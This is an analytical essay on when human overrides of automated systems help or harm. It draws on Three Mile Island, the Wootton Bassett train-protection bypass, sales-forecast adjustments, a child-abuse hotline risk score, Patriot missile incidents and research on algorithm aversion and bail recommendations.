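The harm is well established, but it is less clear how far the operators were to blame. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island criticised the operators' decisions, but also found deficient training, inadequate emergency procedures and a control room badly designed for an accident. Mike Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, goes further and argues that the operators did what their training required. Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, when his crew made the same mistake eighteen months before the accident.

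On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost the water supply to a steam generator, and the pressuriser's relief valve opened and stuck open. The water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the crew shut off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes, the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, realised what was happening and the crew closed the backup valve. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, so there was much less heat to remove, and the reactor came to no serious harm.

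Derivan traces the mistake to a rule that worked for one kind of leak but not another. If a pipe breaks in the water-filled part of the circuit, the water level and pressure fall together. A rising level then means the pumps have replaced the lost water, and the operator should reduce the flow before the system goes solid. But if the leak is in the steam space at the top of the pressuriser, the level can rise while the circuit is still losing water. According to Derivan, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, did not understand this second case and so did not teach it. In the company's training, avoiding a solid system was so important that a trainee who let the system go solid would fail the certification exam.

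He compares the operators to people who learn to drive on a faulty simulator. They learn to steer right whenever the car veers left, even on ice, where they should steer into the skid. They pass the test, then crash on a real icy road because they steer the way they practised.

The best evidence for this argument is an exchange of memos at Babcock & Wilcox in November 1977, after the Davis-Besse incident. Kelly, an engineer, worried that operators had stopped the emergency flow without regard to the pressure, and he suggested new guidelines. His colleague Walters consulted the training department and replied that the crew had responded correctly, given their training. Walters also assumed that level and pressure would move in the same direction during a leak, the same error that had misled the crew.

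Other people saw the danger before the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island cites another Babcock & Wilcox memo, which warned that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, raised similar concerns. Nobody passed the warnings on to the companies that ran the reactors.

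Derivan has a personal stake in clearing the operators, since he made the same decision himself. He also suspects, without offering direct evidence, that the official investigators understood the root cause but left it out, partly because a lawsuit between the plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox was coming. His central point does not depend on that suspicion. Five licensed operators at Davis-Besse either shut off the pumps or accepted the decision, and several more did the same at Three Mile Island. When about a dozen people at two plants independently make the same mistake, a shared cause such as training is a much better explanation than individual carelessness.

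Derivan agrees that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running, so the dispute is about how to prevent such overrides. More careful operators with the same training would probably have followed the same rule, so a plant would need to correct the rule or make its operators wait before they interfere with emergency cooling.

### Wootton Bassett, 2015

The operators at Three Mile Island thought they were protecting the reactor, whereas the crew of a steam train near Wootton Bassett, in the west of England, bypassed a safety system to avoid a delay.

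On 7 March 2015, the locomotive Tangmere, built in 1947, was pulling 13 coaches from Bristol towards Southend on a charter trip run by West Coast Railways. The locomotive had two modern safety systems:

- **The Automatic Warning System** sounds a horn in the cab when the train approaches a signal that is not green, or certain speed restrictions. On Tangmere, the driver had 2.7 seconds to acknowledge the horn by pressing a button. If he was too slow, the brakes came on, and the rules required him to stop the train and call the signaller.
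- **The Train Protection and Warning System** applies the brakes if the train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It works even if the driver has noticed nothing.

Both systems worked the brakes through the same valve. A small tap near the cab floor, called an isolating cock, could lock that valve so that neither system could apply the brakes. The horn and indicator lights kept working normally, so there was little sign in the cab that the train had lost its protection.

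The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) reconstructs what happened from the train's data recorder and witness accounts. At about 5:24 pm, the train was travelling at 59 mph when a horn warned of a temporary speed limit of 85 mph. The limit did not affect this train, which could not legally exceed 75 mph. But the driver took 4.1 seconds to press the button acknowledging the warning, and by then the brakes had started to come on. He signalled to the fireman, who crossed the cab and opened the isolating cock. The braking stopped after about 12 seconds, by which time the train had slowed by 8 mph.

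During those 12 seconds, the horn sounded again, this time for a yellow signal, which meant that the next signal might be red. The driver acknowledged it within half a second, but thought that both warnings were for the speed limit. He was concentrating on getting the brakes released and passed the yellow signal without seeing it. The bypass therefore did harm before the train needed the protection it had lost, because it distracted the driver from the signal.

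The next signal was red. About 350 metres before it, the protection system correctly detected that the train was going too fast, but the open cock kept it from applying the brakes. The driver braked when he saw the red light, probably no more than 230 metres away, which was far too late to stop before it. The train stopped across the junction, about 550 metres past the signal. A passenger train from Swansea to London had gone through the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the red light. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

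The crew had interrupted one automatic brake application and prevented another. When the first application began, the red signal was still more than two kilometres ahead. At the braking rate the investigators estimated for this train, it would have needed about a kilometre to stop from 59 mph.

| What the crew might have done | Where the train would have stopped |
|---|---|
| Let the first braking continue and stopped, as the rules required | More than 1 km before the red signal (rough estimate) |
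| Cancelled the first braking but left the later protection working | About 420 m past the signal |
| Disabled both, as they did | About 550 m past the signal |

The 130-metre difference between the last two rows was important because, at 420 metres, the train would still have blocked part of the junction but would have stopped short of the line that the London train had used. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that working protection would have made a collision between the two trains impossible. But even with the system working, a steam train whose brakes only just met the legal standard could have blocked the London line if it had approached slightly faster.

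### Why the crew opened the cock

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the incident happened mainly because the driver missed the yellow signal and the crew had disabled the train's protection. It found that they disabled it because the driver had not acknowledged the first warning in time and did not want the train to stop, and because neither he nor the fireman saw much risk in using the cock. A steam train takes a long time to get moving again, and crews worried about holding up the trains behind them. The driver knew that the rules required him to stop, but neither man fully understood that the cock also disabled the second system.

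The investigators also found three underlying problems, the first of which was the locomotive's equipment. Drivers could not always hear the horn, which was only a few decibels louder than the noise in the cab when the engine was working hard. Industry guidance recommended at least 15 decibels above the background noise, but the railway's own standard set a maximum volume that made this impossible in a steam locomotive. On the day, the driver also had his head out of the side window because steam and smoke blocked his view through the windscreen. The fireman could easily reach the isolating cock while the train was moving.

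The second problem was the temporary speed limit. Network Rail, which runs the track, had put the warning board in the wrong place, between the yellow signal and the track magnet that set off the horn for that signal. This may have helped convince the driver that the horn was for the speed limit. The third was a weak safety culture at West Coast Railways. The cock should have had a seal that showed whether anyone had used it, but the driver said it never had one in his experience. The company had also stopped sending an inspector on every steam trip, and did not routinely check its data recorders for misuse.

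Crews had used the cock on this locomotive before. Earlier the same day, someone had opened it twice in the depot to release the brakes. The company had recorder data for only three other days on the main line, and on two of them crews had used the cock to cancel automatic braking while carrying passengers. The investigators concluded that this had almost certainly become accepted practice among some of Tangmere's crews.

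The practice may also have occurred on other locomotives. In October 2015, seven months after the incident, another West Coast Railways fireman cancelled automatic braking near Doncaster while the driver was reporting the braking to the signaller by radio. The fireman knew he should not do this but wanted to save time. When the driver noticed the train was moving, he stopped it at once.

The regulator, ORR, prosecuted the company and the driver of the train at Wootton Bassett, and both pleaded guilty to health and safety offences. ORR argued that the company lacked the procedures, training and monitoring to stop deliberate misuse of the protection system. In June 2016, Swindon Crown Court fined the company £200,000 and ordered it to pay £64,000 in costs. The driver, who had ordered the bypass, received a four-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months.

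An earlier American case is harder to judge. In January 1987, freight locomotives passed a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, and moved into the path of an Amtrak passenger train. The collision killed 16 people. The freight crew had reportedly silenced a warning whistle in their cab. The whistle could have prevented the collision only if the crew had responded to it, and a crew that had missed or ignored the signals might have ignored the whistle as well.

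### The overrides that investigators never see

These cases show how overriding a safety system can cause great harm, but not how often it does, because investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong.

Suppose train crews cancel automatic braking 1,000 times over ten years. In 995 cases, the only effect is to avoid a delay. In three cases, the crew prevent something worse, for example by keeping a burning train moving until it is out of a tunnel. In the other two, the train passes a red signal and crashes. The accident reports will describe the two crashes in detail and may never mention the three rescues. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that cancelling automatic braking always ends badly.

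The reports also omit many overrides that could have caused an accident but happened not to. The low power level at Davis-Besse helped limit a potentially disastrous mistake to a minor incident, and reactor operators elsewhere did not learn of it in time. Crews had bypassed Tangmere's brakes before, but the company discovered this from its records only after a train had stopped across a main line. Accident reports therefore undercount both good and bad overrides, and there is no reason to think they omit the same share of each.

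Accident reports help to estimate one part of the break-even rule, the cost of a spoiled decision, which was more than a billion dollars at Three Mile Island. But the rule also depends on how often people spoil right decisions and how often they correct wrong ones. Researchers need records of ordinary days as well as accidents to estimate those rates. Surveys of bypassed guards on factory machines are one such source, since they include machines that have never hurt anyone.

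Train data recorders could provide similar evidence. The three days of data from Tangmere are too few to give a reliable rate, and nobody at the company knew why staff had saved those days. Staff might have already suspected a problem. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered a large-scale analysis of recorder data from other steam trains beyond the scope of its investigation. After the incident, West Coast Railways began to check at least one recording a year for each driver. A larger and more random sample could show how often crews cancel automatic braking, but someone would still have to work out whether the train had needed to stop in each case.

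## The case for overrides: what people know that the system does not

An automated system works from a fixed set of inputs, and sometimes the fact that matters is not among them. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example that researchers still use. A sociologist has an equation that predicts, from a professor's age, subject and personality, whether he will go to the cinema on a given night. The equation gives a probability of 90% for tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the equation and predict that he will stay at home.

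A sociologist who builds an equation to predict cinema visits cannot easily include broken legs, because few people in any sample have just broken one and there is too little data to estimate the effect. Nor could the sociologist list every other fact that is just as rare and decisive. But a person can recognise such a fact the first time it comes up. Supporters of discretion therefore argue that people should be free to override a system even if its average record is better than theirs.

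Meehl was wary of this conclusion because he thought people saw broken legs too often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who can overrule a formula apparently spoil more of its conclusions than they correct. The three psychologists thought clinicians might do better if they made fewer exceptions, but nobody had tested this properly.

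A broken leg is unusually good evidence, since it is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Most private information is weaker, and the break-even rule shows how strong it has to be. With equal stakes, overriding the system whenever a certain cue appears helps only when

*h / f > (1 − e) / e*

As before, *e* is the system's error rate, but *h* is now the share of its errors in which the cue appears, and *f* is the share of its right decisions in which the cue appears. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, *h* must be more than nine times *f*.

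Suppose the equation predicts a cinema trip on 100 nights and is right on 90 of them. The professor looks tired at lunch on 60% of the days when he stays at home, but on only 20% of the days when he goes out. His tiredness is real information that the equation lacks. But a colleague who overrode the equation whenever the professor looked tired would correct six predictions and spoil 18.

### Company forecasts

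Sales forecasts are a good place to test overrides because the computer's original forecast stays on record after someone changes it, so researchers can compare both versions with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer.

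The software extrapolated each product's past sales. Staff then met to review the forecasts and changed one if, for example, they knew of a promotion planned for the following month. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that these changes reduced the average error at the three manufacturers by 3.6 percentage points. The gain was modest because lowering forecasts made them much more accurate, but raising them made them less accurate. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the figures, with errors as percentages of actual sales.

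| Change by staff | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the mean error went up but the median error went down, which suggests that a minority of very bad changes caused most of the added error. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged. In more than a third of upward changes, sales turned out lower than the software had predicted.

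Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured error. A forecast can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%, so percentage errors count upward mistakes more heavily. The gap is smaller when measured by the share of changes in the wrong direction, which avoids this problem. Staff at the manufacturers got the direction wrong in 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward ones.

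Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes to forecasts, the remaining downward changes would have improved accuracy by an average of over 20 points, compared with the actual 3.6 points across all changes. Averaged over every forecast that was actually changed, up or down, the gain from a ban would have been about nine points. Fildes and Goodwin consider a complete ban unrealistic for most companies, and recommend that staff raise forecasts only with care and based on better market information.

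Larger changes were also more likely to be in the right direction. At the manufacturers, the larger half of upward changes were in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller half. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Some small changes looked like attempts by staff to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that review meetings tended to change more of the forecasts that came up early, before people got tired.

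The tendency to forecast too high grew with the size of the change. Staff who had heard about a promotion were often right that sales would rise, but they overestimated the increase.

The comparison that makes the retailer's results look terrible was unfair to its staff. They were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out, rather than the most likely sales. For that purpose, a forecast above actual sales is usually a success. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the retailer because it never defined what its "forecasts" meant, and other managers could easily have misread them.

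Later evidence is less favourable to overrides. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that forecasters' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Forecasters showed little sign of making good use of information the algorithm lacked, and seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), participants kept changing a computer's forecasts even while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. An override is therefore weak evidence that the person knows something the system does not.

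### Supermarket orders

People can also know things about ordinary working days that the system leaves out, as well as one-off events like a broken leg. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), by Karel van Donselaar and colleagues, describes an example from a supermarket chain. A computer system generated instructions for what each store should order and when, and store managers could change the order. The study covered 19,417 combinations of product and store across five stores.

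The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. The computer calculated orders to minimise costs, but the calculation left out the work of unpacking boxes and filling shelves. If 40 cases of tinned tomatoes arrive on the busiest day of the week, someone has to shelve them in a crowded aisle while customers wait at the tills. Bringing the order forward adds a few days of storage costs but makes better use of the staff. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were improving on the system by spreading out this work and keeping products in stock.

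They drew this conclusion from statistical patterns in the orders. They did not compare the stores with others that had followed the computer, as the car-parts retailer's experiment did, so the evidence for a benefit is less direct.

The researchers then wrote a rule that learned from the managers' changes and applied them automatically. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. This result supports the managers' judgement but weakens the case for permanent discretion. If people override a system for the same good reason every week, its designers can make most of those overrides unnecessary by adding the missing cost to the calculation, although rare facts like broken legs are much harder to build in.

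### A faulty score at a child-abuse hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided some of the best evidence for overrides. In August 2016, the county gave its child-abuse hotline staff a tool that displayed a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The tool used public records to estimate how likely it was that the authorities would later remove a child from home, or that someone would call about the child again. Call workers decided whether to send an investigator and could disregard the score, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases with the highest predicted risk of removal.

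The county later discovered that database errors had turned some inputs into zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to hide that a family was at very high risk.

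Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where it should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these choices. Among the families investigated in this range, more than half of those with understated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, workers sent investigators to the highest-risk families about as often as when the displayed risk was correct.

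Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. When the screen wrongly marked a call for mandatory investigation, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all calls with that mark. In the lower bands, an overstated score made little difference to their decisions. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some corrections.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues attribute the corrections mainly to the information available to the workers, who heard the call and could look up the correct values in the county's records. The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff who have always worked with a score might be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

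The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. Someone who read the file and never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern. But the workers did not ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, the share of calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71% for the highest-risk families, while the overall share stayed at around 45%.

The study also used the tool's own corrected score as its main standard for which cases were risky. It therefore shows that people can make up for a broken system, but is much weaker evidence on whether they can improve on a working one. That is still a strong argument for allowing overrides, because a software fault recurs in every case it touches, whereas a tired call worker affects only her own calls. If the county had let the tool decide alone, children with understated scores would have gone without a visit until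 somebody found the fault.

### When people fail to step in

The power to override a system is useful only if people use it when the system is wrong, but they often over-rely on the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes between errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong instruction.

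The US Army's Patriot air-defence system led to errors of commission in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department, Patriots engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also fired on allied aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members.

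John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes both incidents. In the first, the system mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radar (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Commanders then told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired.

The second look failed after radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target and found a US Navy F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

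Operators also need a reason to doubt the system, and these crews had few. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield because its communication links were so weak. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. Without the other changes, crews with more control would still have had trouble judging when to intervene.

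After the second incident, the Air Force came close to shutting the Patriot batteries down by withdrawing their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission, so Hawley thinks this took the Patriot out of combat. The decision did no harm because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, but nobody could have known that in advance.

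Giving people more control does not reliably prevent such mistakes. The US Navy has a similar system, AEGIS, and trains its crews to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. AEGIS lacked this information, which may have helped to mislead the crew.

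Experiments can show more precisely how a wrong prediction affects people who would otherwise have got the answer right. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment they had published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten real intensive care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants reviewed some cases without help and others with an AI system's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes that highlighted the relevant data, or both.

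Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without help, but 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. Some cases that the AI struggled with were easy for participants working alone. But when they saw its wrong predictions for those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, because seeing the predictions stopped them from using what they knew to correct the AI.

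These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the AI helped on average. Most participants were students, and they were reading about past patients whom they could not examine. Nurses on a ward know more than the records contain. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses in four hospital units to score their worry about each patient on a five-point scale. The scores helped to predict who would deteriorate within 24 hours. Nurses at the bedside might therefore resist a misleading prediction better than the participants did. But the AI experiment suggests we should not assume that combining two sources of knowledge will improve decisions just because each is good at different cases.

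### Where overrides tend to help

Private information therefore justifies an override only if the person weighs it well enough to correct more errors than they introduce. People differ widely in this skill. The bail judges all had similar reports to read, but only one in ten beat the algorithm. A manager usually cannot measure anyone's judgement directly, but the studies point to some signs that an override is more likely to help.

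One is that the person wants to make a large change. At the manufacturers, large changes were more often in the right direction, apparently because people needed a good reason before they would risk one. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, advises people to change a forecast only when they have important information that the model lacks. But if a company banned small changes, someone who wanted to add 3% on a hunch might add 15% to get past the rule.

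Overrides can also help when the system has a fault and the person can see evidence of it. Hotline workers could check the county's records themselves, but the Patriot crews saw a false missile track on a display and had little else to compare it with.

Overrides also tend to help when the situation is new to the system but less new to the person. Buyers, for example, knew about recently launched car parts from their suppliers. In Iraq, the situation was new to the Patriot crews too. They had trained for heavy missile attacks, but there were more than 4,000 allied flights for every enemy ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged.

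Faults and new situations raise the system's error rate, so weaker private information is enough to justify an override. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a cue must be more than 99 times as common among its errors as among its right decisions. Hardly any cue short of a broken leg is that strong. But if a fault makes the same system wrong half the time, any cue that is more common among its errors than among its right decisions is enough. A supervisor considering an override should therefore ask whether the system's usual record still applies to the case, as well as whether she has information the system lacks.

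## Whether distrust and fear of blame drive overrides

Private information explains only some of the overrides by bail judges and company forecasters. People may also override a system because they have seen it make mistakes and no longer trust it. Or they may fear blame and choose the decision easiest to defend if it goes wrong. A judge who fears blame might override a system she believes is accurate, so these two explanations need separate evidence.

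### After the algorithm makes a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm's errors puts people off using it. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, played a business-school admissions officer. They received eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast on a scale from 0 to 100 how the person had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

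The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each, another made 15 forecasts of their own, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the fourth went straight to the main task. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for the next ten applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five points of the true result.

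Betting on the model was the better choice for every group, and most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. But people who saw both sets were much less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. The test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

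Two more experiments used a task in which the model had a much bigger advantage. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still reduced the share who bet on it, but the drop was smaller, at roughly 15 percentage points in the larger experiment.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was six. Those who had seen both the model's performance and their own expected it to get about 16 right and themselves about nine, so they still thought the model was better. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, most bet on it, but the share was lower among those who had seen it perform (55%) than among the others (63%).

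Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human, so distrust of the model's accuracy only partly explains their choices. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates beliefs about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of choosing one, and such a dislike could explain these bets. Pride in their own forecasts cannot be the whole reason, because seeing the model err also made people less willing to choose it when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

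In more recent experiments, people avoided an algorithm more after an obvious mistake than after an equally large one that was harder to spot. They responded in much the same way to another person's obvious mistake, which casts some doubt on the idea that people hold machines to a special standard.

### A small amount of control

The same researchers then looked for a way to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, in print 2018), participants forecast how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They were told beforehand that the model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 32% chose the model when they had to either accept its forecasts unchanged or rely entirely on their own, compared with 76% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to ten points.

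A second experiment, with 816 participants, varied the size of the permitted change:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

Cutting the limit on adjustments from ten points to two made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. People also did not use the full adjustment they were allowed. On average, those with a ten-point limit moved forecasts by five points, and those with a five-point limit moved them by less than three.

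People seem to want some say over any forecast that they know to be imperfect, not only a machine's. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Permission to make small changes raised the share who accepted the forecasts by about the same amount in both cases, from 21% to 41% for the person's and from 46% to 69% for the model's. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, likewise treat the choice as giving up control over a decision in return for a better result.

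These experiments complicate the case against overrides, because people who aren't allowed to make small changes may reject the whole system. In a third experiment, people who chose to use the model and could change its forecasts by up to ten points had an average error of 17.9 points, similar to the 18.2 for people who left its forecasts alone. The average error was 20.3 points for those who chose to change forecasts freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves.

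Combining these errors with the shares from the first experiment gives a rough estimate of the total effect. If 32% of people use an unchangeable model and the rest rely on their own forecasts, the average error is about 22.5 points. If 76% use a model they can adjust slightly, the average error falls to about 19.5. This benefit exists only where people are free to refuse the model, so a company that can require its staff to use a forecast has less to gain from letting them change it.

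### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite result. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone was given the same figure, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half read that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were honest, because the figure was an average of earlier guesses, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

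The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

*weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, and 30% when it was labelled as human. At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was given advice of 163 would have moved to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one. Logg and colleagues also found that people relied more on advice labelled as an algorithm's when predicting the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. They asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

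The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and participants in the 2015 experiments did not avoid the model before seeing its mistakes either. Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task without showing any past performance. In that version, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own, so some apparent distrust of algorithms is people's confidence in their own judgment. Finally, a person who moves 45% of the way towards advice has still rejected more than half of it, and in the 2015 experiments that person would have had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none.

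People who supervise a system at work have usually seen it fail, and their alternative to relying on it is usually their own judgement. In both respects, their situation is closer to that of participants in the experiments that found aversion.

Reviews published in 2025 did not find that people generally reject algorithms. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, with a standardised difference of −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical response to the human version would be more favourable than about 58% of responses to the AI version, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The project's website, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, reports smaller effects in more realistic studies, so laboratory percentages may not apply directly to a workplace.

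MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another review, which covered 163 studies. The review found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not require attention to someone's individual circumstances. They tend to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Company staff regularly change computer forecasts of product sales, even though MIT Sloan lists forecasting product sales among the tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. People's general attitudes are therefore a poor guide to what they will do when the forecast is part of their own job.

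### Who takes the blame

In the laboratory, a participant who makes a bad choice loses a few dollars and answers to nobody. When a bail judge releases someone who commits another crime, the newspaper may report it, but if she sets bail that the person cannot pay, nobody learns that the detention was needless. A judge who fears blame therefore has a reason to be strict even if she trusts a prediction of low risk.

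*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's bail system to look for this effect. After an arrest, a court officer added up points for factors such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. The officer then telephoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but the system did not recommend a decision.

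In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but did not change how risk was scored. Judges could still demand money if they gave a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". If recommendations influence judges only by giving them information about risk, the law should have had no effect, since judges already had that information. If recommendations also protect judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient.

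Judges did become more lenient. After the law, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk cases in which they set no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from about 31%. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases, which received no recommendation.

For a stricter test, Albright compared people just below the high-risk line with people just above it. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because the word "high" made judges stricter, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2 points. That is an increase in lenient decisions of about 40%, relative to the 16% of people just above the line who avoided money bail.

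However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so the recommendation may not explain the whole change. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright compared lenient decisions just above and below the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by an estimated 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

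Judges also became more lenient in cases where they could have learned almost nothing from the risk level. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, the share without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright explains these results with a simple model, in which a judge demands money when

*chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of jail × blame for jailing*

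Suppose a judge predicts a 20% chance of misconduct and counts the blame for it as 10, and predicts a 50% chance that money bail leads to jail and counts the blame for that as 3. The expected blame is 2 for misconduct and 1.5 for jail, so she demands money. If a recommendation lets her share the blame for misconduct with the legislature, and the 10 falls to 7, the expected blame for misconduct drops to 1.4 and she releases the person, although her prediction has not changed. Albright writes that algorithms can work "through preferences as well as predictions".

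The Kentucky data are strong evidence that recommendations do more than give judges information, but the data do not measure blame. In the model, judges care only about their reputations. Real judges might instead have followed the recommendation because they thought a state law deserved respect, or because they had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation. Albright supports the blame explanation with examples, such as a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over the low bail of a person who later committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail did not fit the person's risk assessment.

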